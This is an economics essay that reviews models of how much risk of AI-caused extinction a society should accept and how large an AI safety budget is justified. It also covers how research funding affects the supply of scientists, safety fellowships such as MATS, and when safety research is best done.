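The argument holds only if the value of life rises faster than income. In Jones's function, it rises roughly γ times as fast as income once people are well off. He reports that direct evidence is hard to find. A meta-analysis by Viscusi and Aldy (2003) found that, across studies, a 1 percent rise in income goes with a rise of less than 1 percent in the value of life. If that is right, the ratio of the value of life to income falls as people get richer, and Jones's conclusion fails. Costa and Kahn (2004) and Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000) instead looked at changes over time and found that the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of about 2. Studies over time are more relevant because the question is about societies growing richer, but two studies are little evidence for the claim.

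Other behaviour gives indirect estimates of γ. Research on asset prices and labour supply tends to put it above 1, often above 1.5. Studies of how readily people shift consumption from one year to another have mixed results, and a few imply a γ below 1. Health spending fits the theory better. It was a larger share of the economy in 2010 than in 1971 in all 16 OECD countries that reported data for both years. This would be expected if people spend a larger share of their income on survival as they get richer, although Jones warns that health spending also covers things like knee replacements and cosmetic surgery. In a paper with three co-authors, whose abstract appears in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he puts the average value-of-life factor across countries since 1960 at nearly 3, half his figure for the United States today. The lower figure is consistent with the theory, but an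 average like this doesn't isolate the effect of income.

On balance, the evidence favours a γ above 1 but does not establish it. The cautious results in Jones's first AI model also require less extrapolation than the reckless ones. With γ at 2, society stops when it is 57 percent richer, and many people are already that rich. The log-utility result depends on an assumption about how people 55 times richer than today's Americans would value their lives.

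### The utility of death and the ceiling on utility

Only the difference in utility between living and dying matters, so the utility of death could be set at a number other than zero if ū changed by the same amount. With death at zero and no ū, utility at γ = 2 would be −1/c, and death would be better than life at every level of consumption. Even with ū, life is not worth living below some level of consumption, 0.2 in the roulette example, but Jones thinks such levels are too low to matter in practice.

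Doubling ū from 5 to 10 in that example halves the consumption at which research stops, to about 2.1. Jones infers ū from the value of a statistical life, which is a sensible way to value a small reduction in risk, such as that from a slightly safer car. To use it for extinction, he has to treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The two are the same for a self-interested individual, but Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

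The ceiling on utility is harder to defend from data, because nobody can tell from today's incomes whether one exists. It explains why infinite wealth is worth so little in the second AI model, but someone who expects great wealth to bring experiences unlike anything money buys now could reasonably reject it. Jones replies that without a ceiling, which is the case when γ is 1 or less, a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. In the roulette model, research stops even with log utility, which has no ceiling, but without a ceiling it can stop so late that stopping offers little protection.

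### Counting future generations

Each person in the roulette model cares only about her own life. This makes caution harder to justify, but the case for it still holds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, likewise finds large safety budgets justified without giving weight to future generations.

Giving the future more weight has a less predictable effect. If AI immediately brings infinite consumption but leaves mortality unchanged, lowering the discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the combined rate of discounting and mortality approaches zero, because extinction would forfeit an endless future. If AI also halves mortality, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

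The 91 percent comes from the way mortality enters the sum. The combined rate is 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case he also tries, where the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

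Jones revised the second model before publishing it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). According to Jones, the new version can lower the discount rate on future generations without changing the rate at which people discount their own futures. Jones's 2025 slides put the risk worth taking to halve mortality at 25 percent when γ is 3, even if the planner does not discount future generations.

That figure is easy to reconstruct. If people discount their own futures at 1 percent a year and face 1 percent mortality, a lifetime is worth 1/0.02 = 50 undiscounted years. Halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. Since 50 is three quarters of 67, the gamble breaks even at a 25 percent risk. Every later generation makes the same proportional gain, so the number of generations does not affect the break-even risk.

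It cancels only because the choice is now or never. Suppose safety work could make the same AI less dangerous in twenty years. People who die in the meantime would miss out on longer lives, but extinction would prevent every later generation from living at all, so a planner who weighs all generations equally would have a strong reason to wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and then apply his cut-offs to the remaining risk.

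## How large a safety budget can be justified

The cut-offs in *The AI Dilemma* help a planner decide whether to accept a given risk from AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. He again starts from the $10 million value of a statistical life.

### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

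The $10 million is the sum of many small payments. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists ask people what they would pay, or infer it from the price of smoke alarms and the extra wages for dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

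Jones's argument has five steps:

1. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million.
2. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to an average person.
3. GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's income. But it is a single payment that protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life.
4. If the danger will come at some point in the next 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time. That makes $5,000 a year, or 5 to 6 percent of GDP.
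5. Safety spending will remove only part of the risk, so the justified budget also depends on how effective the spending is.

The second step extrapolates the most from the evidence, because studies measure what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies the result to a risk a hundred times larger. People who had already given up much of their income would value each remaining dollar more, which his formal model takes into account. The 5 percent in the fourth step is also an upper limit, because it is what would be worth paying to remove the whole risk.

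### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the pandemic as an example of a country giving up income to reduce the risk of death. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, and he puts the mortality rate at around 0.3 percent. People cut back so much on work, shopping and travel that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. At the same price per unit of risk, a 1 percent risk from AI would justify spending about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years.

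Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two co-authors estimated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. Either the United States did far too little, or the method overstates what people are willing to pay.

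The 0.3 percent is also the death rate that occurred despite the 4 percent loss of output, so the comparison leaves out the deaths that giving up this output prevented. People who stayed at home protected themselves immediately, whereas a dollar spent on AI safety research protects everyone very slightly, at some unknown date, if the research works.

### The planner's budget

In Jones's model, a planner spends a share s of GDP on safety every year for T years, and people consume the rest. At the end of that time, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. She should raise s until the consumption lost to the last dollar is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones writes this condition as

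s/(1 − s) = η · δ · v

Here δ is the one-off probability of extinction rather than a hazard rate, and η is the percentage by which δ falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With a life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, v is about 180. Jones takes 1 percent for δ and 0.01 as a low value for η, which gives a budget of 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

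Because η changes as spending rises, he also needs a curve that links spending to risk. He assumes that money can remove only a fraction φ of the initial risk δ₀, however much people spend. Spending one full year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of that removable part, and a second year's GDP would remove the same fraction of what was left. The risk after T years is then

δ = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·(1 − ξ)^(sT)

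In the baseline, the initial risk is 1 percent, T is 10 years, and φ and ξ are both one half. In his slides, Jones explains more simply that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He sets γ at 2.

| Change from the baseline | Best budget, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
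| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The last row also counts future people, as many as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the loss from extinction and raises the budget more than any other change in the table.

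The initial risk, the removable fraction and the value of life enter the calculation only as a product, so halving any one of them halves the benefit and cuts the budget to 8.3 percent. But people know the value of life to within a factor of two or three, while their estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold or more, so in practice the amount of risk that money can remove matters most.

The effectiveness of spending, ξ, affects the budget differently. At ξ = 0.2 the budget is low because spending removes little risk. At ξ = 0.8 it is below the baseline because a smaller sum already removes most of the risk that spending can remove.

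The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones approximates this rule as

ξ · T · WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is what the planner would give to eliminate the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives, and after discounting her life is worth about 120 years of consumption, of which 0.5 percent is 0.6. The left side of the rule is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so she should spend. If φ or ξ were a fifth as large, it would be 0.6, and she should spend nothing. The change is abrupt. In the exact version of the model, the budget is 8.3 percent of GDP at an initial risk of 0.5 percent, about 2.7 percent at 0.3 percent, and zero below about 0.24 percent.

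To allow for uncertainty, Jones runs the model ten million times, drawing each input uniformly at random. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The average budget is 8.1 percent of GDP. The budget is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the budget is zero in only 13 percent of the runs.

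### Counting the cost of every year

These budgets are too large on Jones's own figures. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Yet the planner in the model spends 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, or 158 percent of a year's GDP, even though she would pay only 60 percent of a year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk.

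The planner's condition counts the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. If the cost of every year is counted, T drops out of the rule for a zero budget, which becomes roughly ξ · WTP < 1. In the baseline, the left side is then 0.3 instead of 3. Every budget in the table falls to zero except the last, which falls to about 2.7 percent of GDP. By a rough calculation, about five in six of the random runs would give a budget of zero, or about half if the initial risk can reach 10 percent.

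A large budget can still be justified, but only if the risk is larger or safety is cheaper than Jones's baseline assumes. With his other values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP a year. His five-step argument is unaffected because he spreads the $100,000 over 20 years. His quick estimate of 1.8 percent has the same problem, and correcting it for a ten-year period gives 0.18 percent of GDP. That is still about $56 billion a year, using Gilson's (2026) figure of more than $310 billion for 1 percent of US GDP.

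The quick estimate stays above zero and the baseline does not because they rest on different assumptions about how much the first dollars reduce the risk. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars reduces it hardly more than the thousandth billion does. Most research fields have a few cheap, promising projects and many expensive, doubtful ones, so a small budget probably achieves more per dollar than his curve implies.

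### What a planner would pay for certain safety

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach even larger sums in the 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner first decides whether to develop an AI that would take over the main economic decisions and raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, she accepts a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. She would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. If the hazard rose with the logarithm of consumption, she would never develop the AI.

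These limits are far stricter than those in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where a planner with a γ of 2 accepted a risk of nearly 5 percent. Much of the difference arises because Growiec and Prettner place a higher value on life. They set utility at zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with about 6 times in Jones's figures for the United States. The amounts people pay for smoke alarms and the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs do not support a ratio as high as 430.

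They then assume that nobody can stop AI and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. They use logarithmic utility, which implies a more believable ratio of about 11. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. She would give up about 25 percent to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years.

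An 87.5 percent cut in consumption is less extreme than it sounds because, when consumption grows by 30 percent a year, it recovers in about seven years. The planner is in effect postponing higher consumption. At 5 percent growth, she would still give up about 71 percent.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety on a "colossal" scale. But their estimate is the most a planner would pay for a guarantee of safety, and no such guarantee is available. Their calculation has no counterpart to Jones's ξ, so it can't be used to work out how much the planner should spend on research that might fail.

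### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of things a government could buy and ask whether they are worth the price. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates of 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if it is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

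Their proposed package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
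- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, that is $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even on these cautious figures, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. They think the package is more likely to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If they use that figure, value each life at $11.8 million and apply a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

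At most $10 billion of their itemised costs, which total about $320 billion, is for AI safety and governance. Most of the total goes to preventing pandemics, including a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens. They argue that this part would be worthwhile even if it only prevented pandemics like Covid-19, which happen about once a century. One estimate puts the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. They can therefore justify pandemic spending by how often pandemics have happened, but have to rely on forecasts to justify AI spending.

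Shulman and Thornley avoid basing their argument on distant generations for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And anyone who does accept this should be willing to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never tolerate.

They also think that leaving those generations out makes little difference to safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary test and each further one adds less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.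 Similarly, in Jones's table, giving weight to future people nearly doubles the budget but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67 to 0.56 percent.

The amount worth spending also depends on who pays. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points would fail Shulman and Thornley's cautious test for the United States alone, but could pass if several countries shared the cost. Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion in *Existential AI risk*, her published discussion of his paper, but points out that he does not say who would do the spending. She suggests extending the model so that each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens. A government that counted only its own citizens' lives would spend too little, because other countries would benefit from its research without paying.

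### What a dollar of safety research buys

Jones's ξ, like β in the hazard function, is a guess because nobody has measured what safety research achieves. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (more than a thousandfold), a commenter objected that a summary of the argument left out how much risk each dollar removes. The commenter also doubted that this number is positive, because many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

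If each American life is worth $10 million, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Ignoring discounting, $100 billion of safety spending is therefore justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. In his slides, Jones calls a budget of this size, a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. But on his baseline curve, the first $100 billion lowers the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, a third of what is needed. Shulman and Thornley's assumption implies a reduction of 0.025 percentage points per $100 billion, several times what is needed, although the catastrophe they consider would kill five people in nine rather than everyone.

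Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. Jones chose one half as a middle value for ξ, and Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and agree that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They answer the objection by arguing that the benefit only has to exceed some low value. In his discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari similarly argues that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem.

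Both replies are fair, but they support a modest budget better than a vast one. The best $1 billion of AI safety research plausibly lowers the risk by the 0.00003 points needed to justify it. It is much harder to believe that the hundredth billion does the same, and harder still that the research stays this effective up to a budget of several percent of GDP. A planner who doesn't know how effective the research is would do better to expand the budget in stages and look for signs of progress than to choose a share of GDP from a formula.

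The risk estimates are judgments too. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate of 0.38 percent from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. If we count every year's cost and keep Jones's other baseline values, a 5 percent risk justifies spending about 8 percent of GDP a year, while a 0.38 percent risk justifies spending nothing. These estimates may cover longer periods than Jones's ten years, so even the 5 percent estimate may not justify spending that much now. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording led to implausible changes in researchers' answers about when advanced AI would arrive.

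Disagreement about the risk matters less for small budgets. Even at a risk of only 0.38 percent, $100 billion is worth spending if it removes just under 1 percent of that risk.

### Spending later

A growing economy might also do better to invest now and buy safety when it is richer. Branwen (2014), in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, argues that economic growth and better technology may be the most effective way to reduce existential risk in the long run. Based on his model, he suggests raising safety spending gradually as wealth grows, but he presents this as a possibility that needs more research. At a 7 percent return, a country that invests $100 billion today would have almost $200 billion to spend on safety in ten years.

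Investing the money for ten years before spending it only helps if the catastrophe doesn't happen first. Spending early is better if it would have lowered the risk during those ten years by more than about 0.003 points, because the expected lives saved are then worth more than the interest. Shulman and Thornley already account for the return on other investments by discounting the benefit at 7 percent, and their package still passes the cost-benefit test. The case for waiting is much stronger for a danger that is probably a century away, such as a large asteroid.

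The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the extra labour a rich society devotes to safety will be enough to control the risks, according to a *Summary* of his *High Risk, Low Reward*. He also thinks that new technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the worst risks, so a country's risks could grow faster than its wealth.

The better reason to wait is that later research may be more productive, as Christiano expects. Money spent too early may fund work on problems that turn out not to matter. But in some research each experiment depends on the last, so doubling the money later does not halve the time it takes. Training researchers also takes time, so a country that plans to spend heavily in ten years has to start training them well before then.

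## Why more money does not quickly bring more researchers

A safety budget lowers the hazard only through the work it pays for, and people do most of that work. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) writes research spending as E = N × w, where N is the number of scientists and engineers and w is their average wage. If wages double, spending can double without adding any researchers.

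### How the number of researchers responds to pay

The supply elasticity of researchers is the percentage by which their number rises when pay rises by 1 percent. Romer starts from an elasticity of zero, which means a research subsidy only raises wages. He considers this a useful first approximation because people choose a scientific career years before they earn anything from it, often without knowing what it pays. A doctorate alone takes 4 to 8 years. When Romer's assistant asked 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering for application materials, none told him what their graduates earned, though most of the business schools he approached did.

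Suppose a field has 100 researchers who earn $200,000 each, and the supply elasticity is 0.5. Headcount then rises with the square root of pay, so the total wage bill rises with pay to the power 1.5. Doubling the budget from $20 million to $40 million raises pay by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59 percent, and headcount by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 percent. Almost $12 million of the extra $20 million pays for raises for the original 100 researchers.

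Output may grow even less than headcount, as it does in Aschenbrenner's model. If output grows with headcount to the power 0.75, doubling the budget raises output by only 19 percent. The next table shows the effect of doubling the budget at other elasticities.

| Supply elasticity | Pay | Headcount | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | +59% | +26% | +19% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | +30% |
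| 2 | +26% | +59% | +41% |
| Unlimited | 0% | +100% | +68% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the field's output would take sixteen times the original budget.

The elasticity is higher over a decade than over a year, because students have time to train. Romer reports that American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural science and engineering from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and 19,000 in 1995. Foreigners accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Their doctorates doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 a year between 1986 and 1995, while those of American citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. American undergraduates responded less. Undergraduate degrees in computer science rose in the mid-1980s but fell in the 1990s to about their early-1980s level, despite the spread of the personal computer.

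### How much research spending goes into wages

The best-known estimate comes from Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared federal research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994. The wage data came from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Between 1980 and 1984, a defence build-up raised federal research spending by 11 percent relative to GDP. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column about the study, adds that mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, had no such gains. This difference makes it more likely that the spending caused the rises.

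Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count pay rises as extra research. If so, roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in research was only higher pay. The column in Forbes ASAP went further and reported that most of the money went into salaries.

Later studies find the same effect on pay, but they also find that the amount of research increases. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004. When the share of a researcher's wage that the government subsidised rose by 10 percent, pay rose by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. If new researchers had been arriving fast enough to bring pay back down, the long-run increase should have been smaller than the short-run one.

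Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, avoided the problem of wages by counting researchers instead of dollars. Using data on businesses in OECD countries from 1980 to 2005, they found that both grants and tax incentives raised the number of researchers. They also describe Wolff and Reinthaler's study of 17 countries, in which subsidies raised research spending about 20 percent more than research employment. Some of that gap may come from spending on extra equipment rather than higher pay. Thomson and Jensen also point out that firms paying more may be hiring better researchers, but none of these studies can measure researcher quality.

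A very low elasticity also doesn't fit well with the long-run results of public research. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied postwar changes in the research budgets of five American agencies and found that more non-defence funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity, with implied returns of 140 to 210 percent. Such gains would be very unlikely if nearly all of the money had gone to raising wages. Goolsbee found the largest effects in defence, where the government suddenly wanted many more people from a few narrow specialities. AI safety is also a narrow speciality, so a rapid increase in its budget might resemble the defence build-up more than the average research programme.

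Rapid growth can also leave a field with more researchers than it can support. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003. Universities trained more scientists and built new laboratories. The increases then stopped, and inflation began to erode the budget. The Scientist's *Double research funding?*, whose author generally favours more money for science, concluded that the surge had hurt American life scientists.

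### What it takes to make a scientist change topic

A field can avoid the long wait for new graduates by attracting scientists who work on other topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what this costs at the NIH. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. Sometimes the agency instead requests applications on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million to fund them.

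Myers used an algorithm to score how closely each request matched a scientist's earlier publications. It rates two texts as similar if they share many rare terms. A scientist gains from applying if the grant she can expect is worth more than the trouble of changing direction, so Myers could use who applied to estimate how much money makes up for a less familiar topic. His model also accounts for competition, because a scientist who expects many rivals has less chance of winning.

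Scientists cared as much about a difference of one standard deviation in a project's similarity to their earlier work as about a fourfold difference in expected funding. The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) gives the equivalent as an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change of direction. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, working on a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further from her earlier work than testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys.

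According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 percent, a shift that is common in the data. No common NIH grant is that large. Myers also compared winning and losing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

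These sums pay for a whole laboratory rather than a salary, and one instrument can cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who turns to safety can keep using the same kind of computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. If scientists had been avoiding those topics for good reasons, the estimates overstate what an ordinary change of topic costs. Myers also finds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than make up for the expense.

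Changing fields is difficult even early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral applicants from other disciplines are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions disadvantage, which suggests that newcomers need contacts in the field as well as money.

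### Training people for AI safety

None of these estimates comes from the field of AI. In AI safety, a 12-week fellowship called MATS tries to provide such contacts by pairing newcomers with experienced researchers from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, government institutes and non-profit organisations. MATS reported 446 fellows over four years in its call for applications for summer 2026. Twelve weeks may be enough to redirect someone who can already do research, but learning to do research takes years.

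According to a MATS announcement, 80 percent of fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have founded startups in the field. Many of them would probably have gone into safety anyway, since they had applied to a safety fellowship, so the programme's effect is smaller than 80 percent. According to an analysis of the MATS alumni survey from 2025, the 123 respondents were disproportionately successful, and their accounts of how much the programme helped them are subjective.

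Each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, so the number of experienced researchers willing to mentor limits how many people the programme can train. Extra money for stipends would not change this. The shortage of mentors is probably a bigger problem than the research time they give up. If each mentor spent a fifth of her time on the programme for 12 weeks, a cohort would take up less than five researcher-years. Even if the fellowship made the difference for only one fellow in ten, it would add 12 safety researchers. It takes much longer to produce more people who know the field well enough to supervise. MATS, which calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, is now moving to three cohorts a year, so its existing mentors may have to supervise more often.

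Safety organisations also have to keep the people they train. The summer stipend is $15,000, or about $65,000 a year at the same rate, with housing and meals on top. Graduates with machine-learning skills can work for capability teams instead, and those teams may also raise other employers' costs. Goolsbee found that government projects drove up engineers' wages even at firms that received no government money, which could then afford less research. If AI companies similarly bid up the pay of machine-learning researchers, a safety charity with a fixed budget can employ fewer of them. The charity has to ask its donors for more money to cover the higher wages, whereas a company may recover them by selling a better model.

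### Hiring from capability teams or from outside the field

The elasticity of 0.5 in the illustration describes a whole field. Safety organisations are a small part of the market for AI researchers, so they could grow much faster by hiring from the rest of it. The field in the earlier example has 950 capability researchers and 50 safety researchers. If nobody can join from outside, researchers will do either kind of work for the same pay, and capability employers keep their total wage bill constant, safety organisations have to bid up pay across the field by about 5.6 percent to attract 50 more people. Capability employers can then afford only 900 researchers. The safety budget has to grow to about 2.1 times its original size, whereas doubling a whole field at an elasticity of 0.5 would take eight times the budget.

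Few researchers are indifferent to what they work on. If safety organisations had to pay everyone twice the market rate to get 50 people to switch, their budget would have to rise more than fourfold. Some capability researchers would switch for less because they worry about the danger, but they are probably the first to switch, and each further recruit may cost more.

Society also loses some of the technology's benefits when safety teams hire from capability teams. A planner who thinks capability work is moving too fast might welcome the slowdown. But it lasts only if the capability teams can't replace the people they lose, so it depends on the same low supply elasticity that limits what a general increase in research budgets can achieve. If there are plenty of new machine-learning graduates, the capability teams will soon fill their vacancies.

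Recruiting from outside AI takes people from other fields rather than from capability work. A biologist who moves into AI safety may leave a vaccine project short of staff. She also needs training, and she may later use her new skills on a capability team. This risk seems acceptable at the rates MATS reports. Even if the fifth of its graduates who do not go into safety all joined capability teams, the programme would add four safety researchers for each capability researcher, in a field where capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by 19 to 1.

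Planners who need safety work to start within a year or two can find large numbers of people only in capability teams and closely related fields. Planners with ten years to prepare can train newcomers and leave more of the existing researchers where they are.

### Whether to do the research now or train people first

Toby Ord considered how to use those years in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Because a distant danger is hard to see clearly, people who start early may work on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or do something that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done when he wrote the essay was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

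Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. A field heading in the wrong direction loses less if its researchers notice soon. A researcher who learns a skill early can use it for longer, and people recruited early have more time to recruit others. Ord suggested that one hour spent building the field could produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing directions, improving skills and attracting people, and leaving most research on particular risks until afterward.

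Ord makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, or that makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics. He also makes one for projects with many steps that must be done in order, because hiring more people can't make up for a late start. He is least sure about this last exception, because the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most.

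The history of early AI safety work only partly supports Ord. Christiano's 2017 experiments with human feedback were useful in products within about five years, even though the models he started with were soon out of date. His work on debate fits Ord's warning better, because it had to wait for much larger models. So does the TruthfulQA benchmark, which turned out to measure largely general capability. A few examples can't show how quickly safety research loses its value, and Ord's figure of a tenth is a guess. Methods seem to stay useful longer than results about a single model.

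The case for training people first also depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose a researcher gives up a year of her own work to train two newcomers, who become productive four years from now. If the danger arrives in ten years, she has gained twelve years of research for the one she gave up. If it arrives in four, her year produced no research at all. Ord expected to have about 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. The decade he set aside for building the field ended in 2024, and by his own reasoning more of the effort should now go into research on specific dangers. His later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan a portfolio of work that accounts for this uncertainty. On that view, some experienced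 safety researchers should be training newcomers even if others think there is no time left for it.

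## How a planner would divide the scientists

Even if higher pay attracts few new researchers for years, a planner can still decide what the existing ones work on. Jones and Aschenbrenner model that decision for a whole economy, using almost the same equations. The results below come from the April 2013 draft of Jones's *Life and Growth* (published in 2016) and the September 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*. The abstract of Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper reports the same main result, but his later versions with Trammell use a different model.

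### Workers, scientists and ideas

Everyone in the model is either a scientist or a worker. Capability scientists add to the stock of consumption ideas, A, and safety scientists to the stock of protection ideas, B. New ideas arrive each year at the rates

Ȧ = S_a^λ · A^φ

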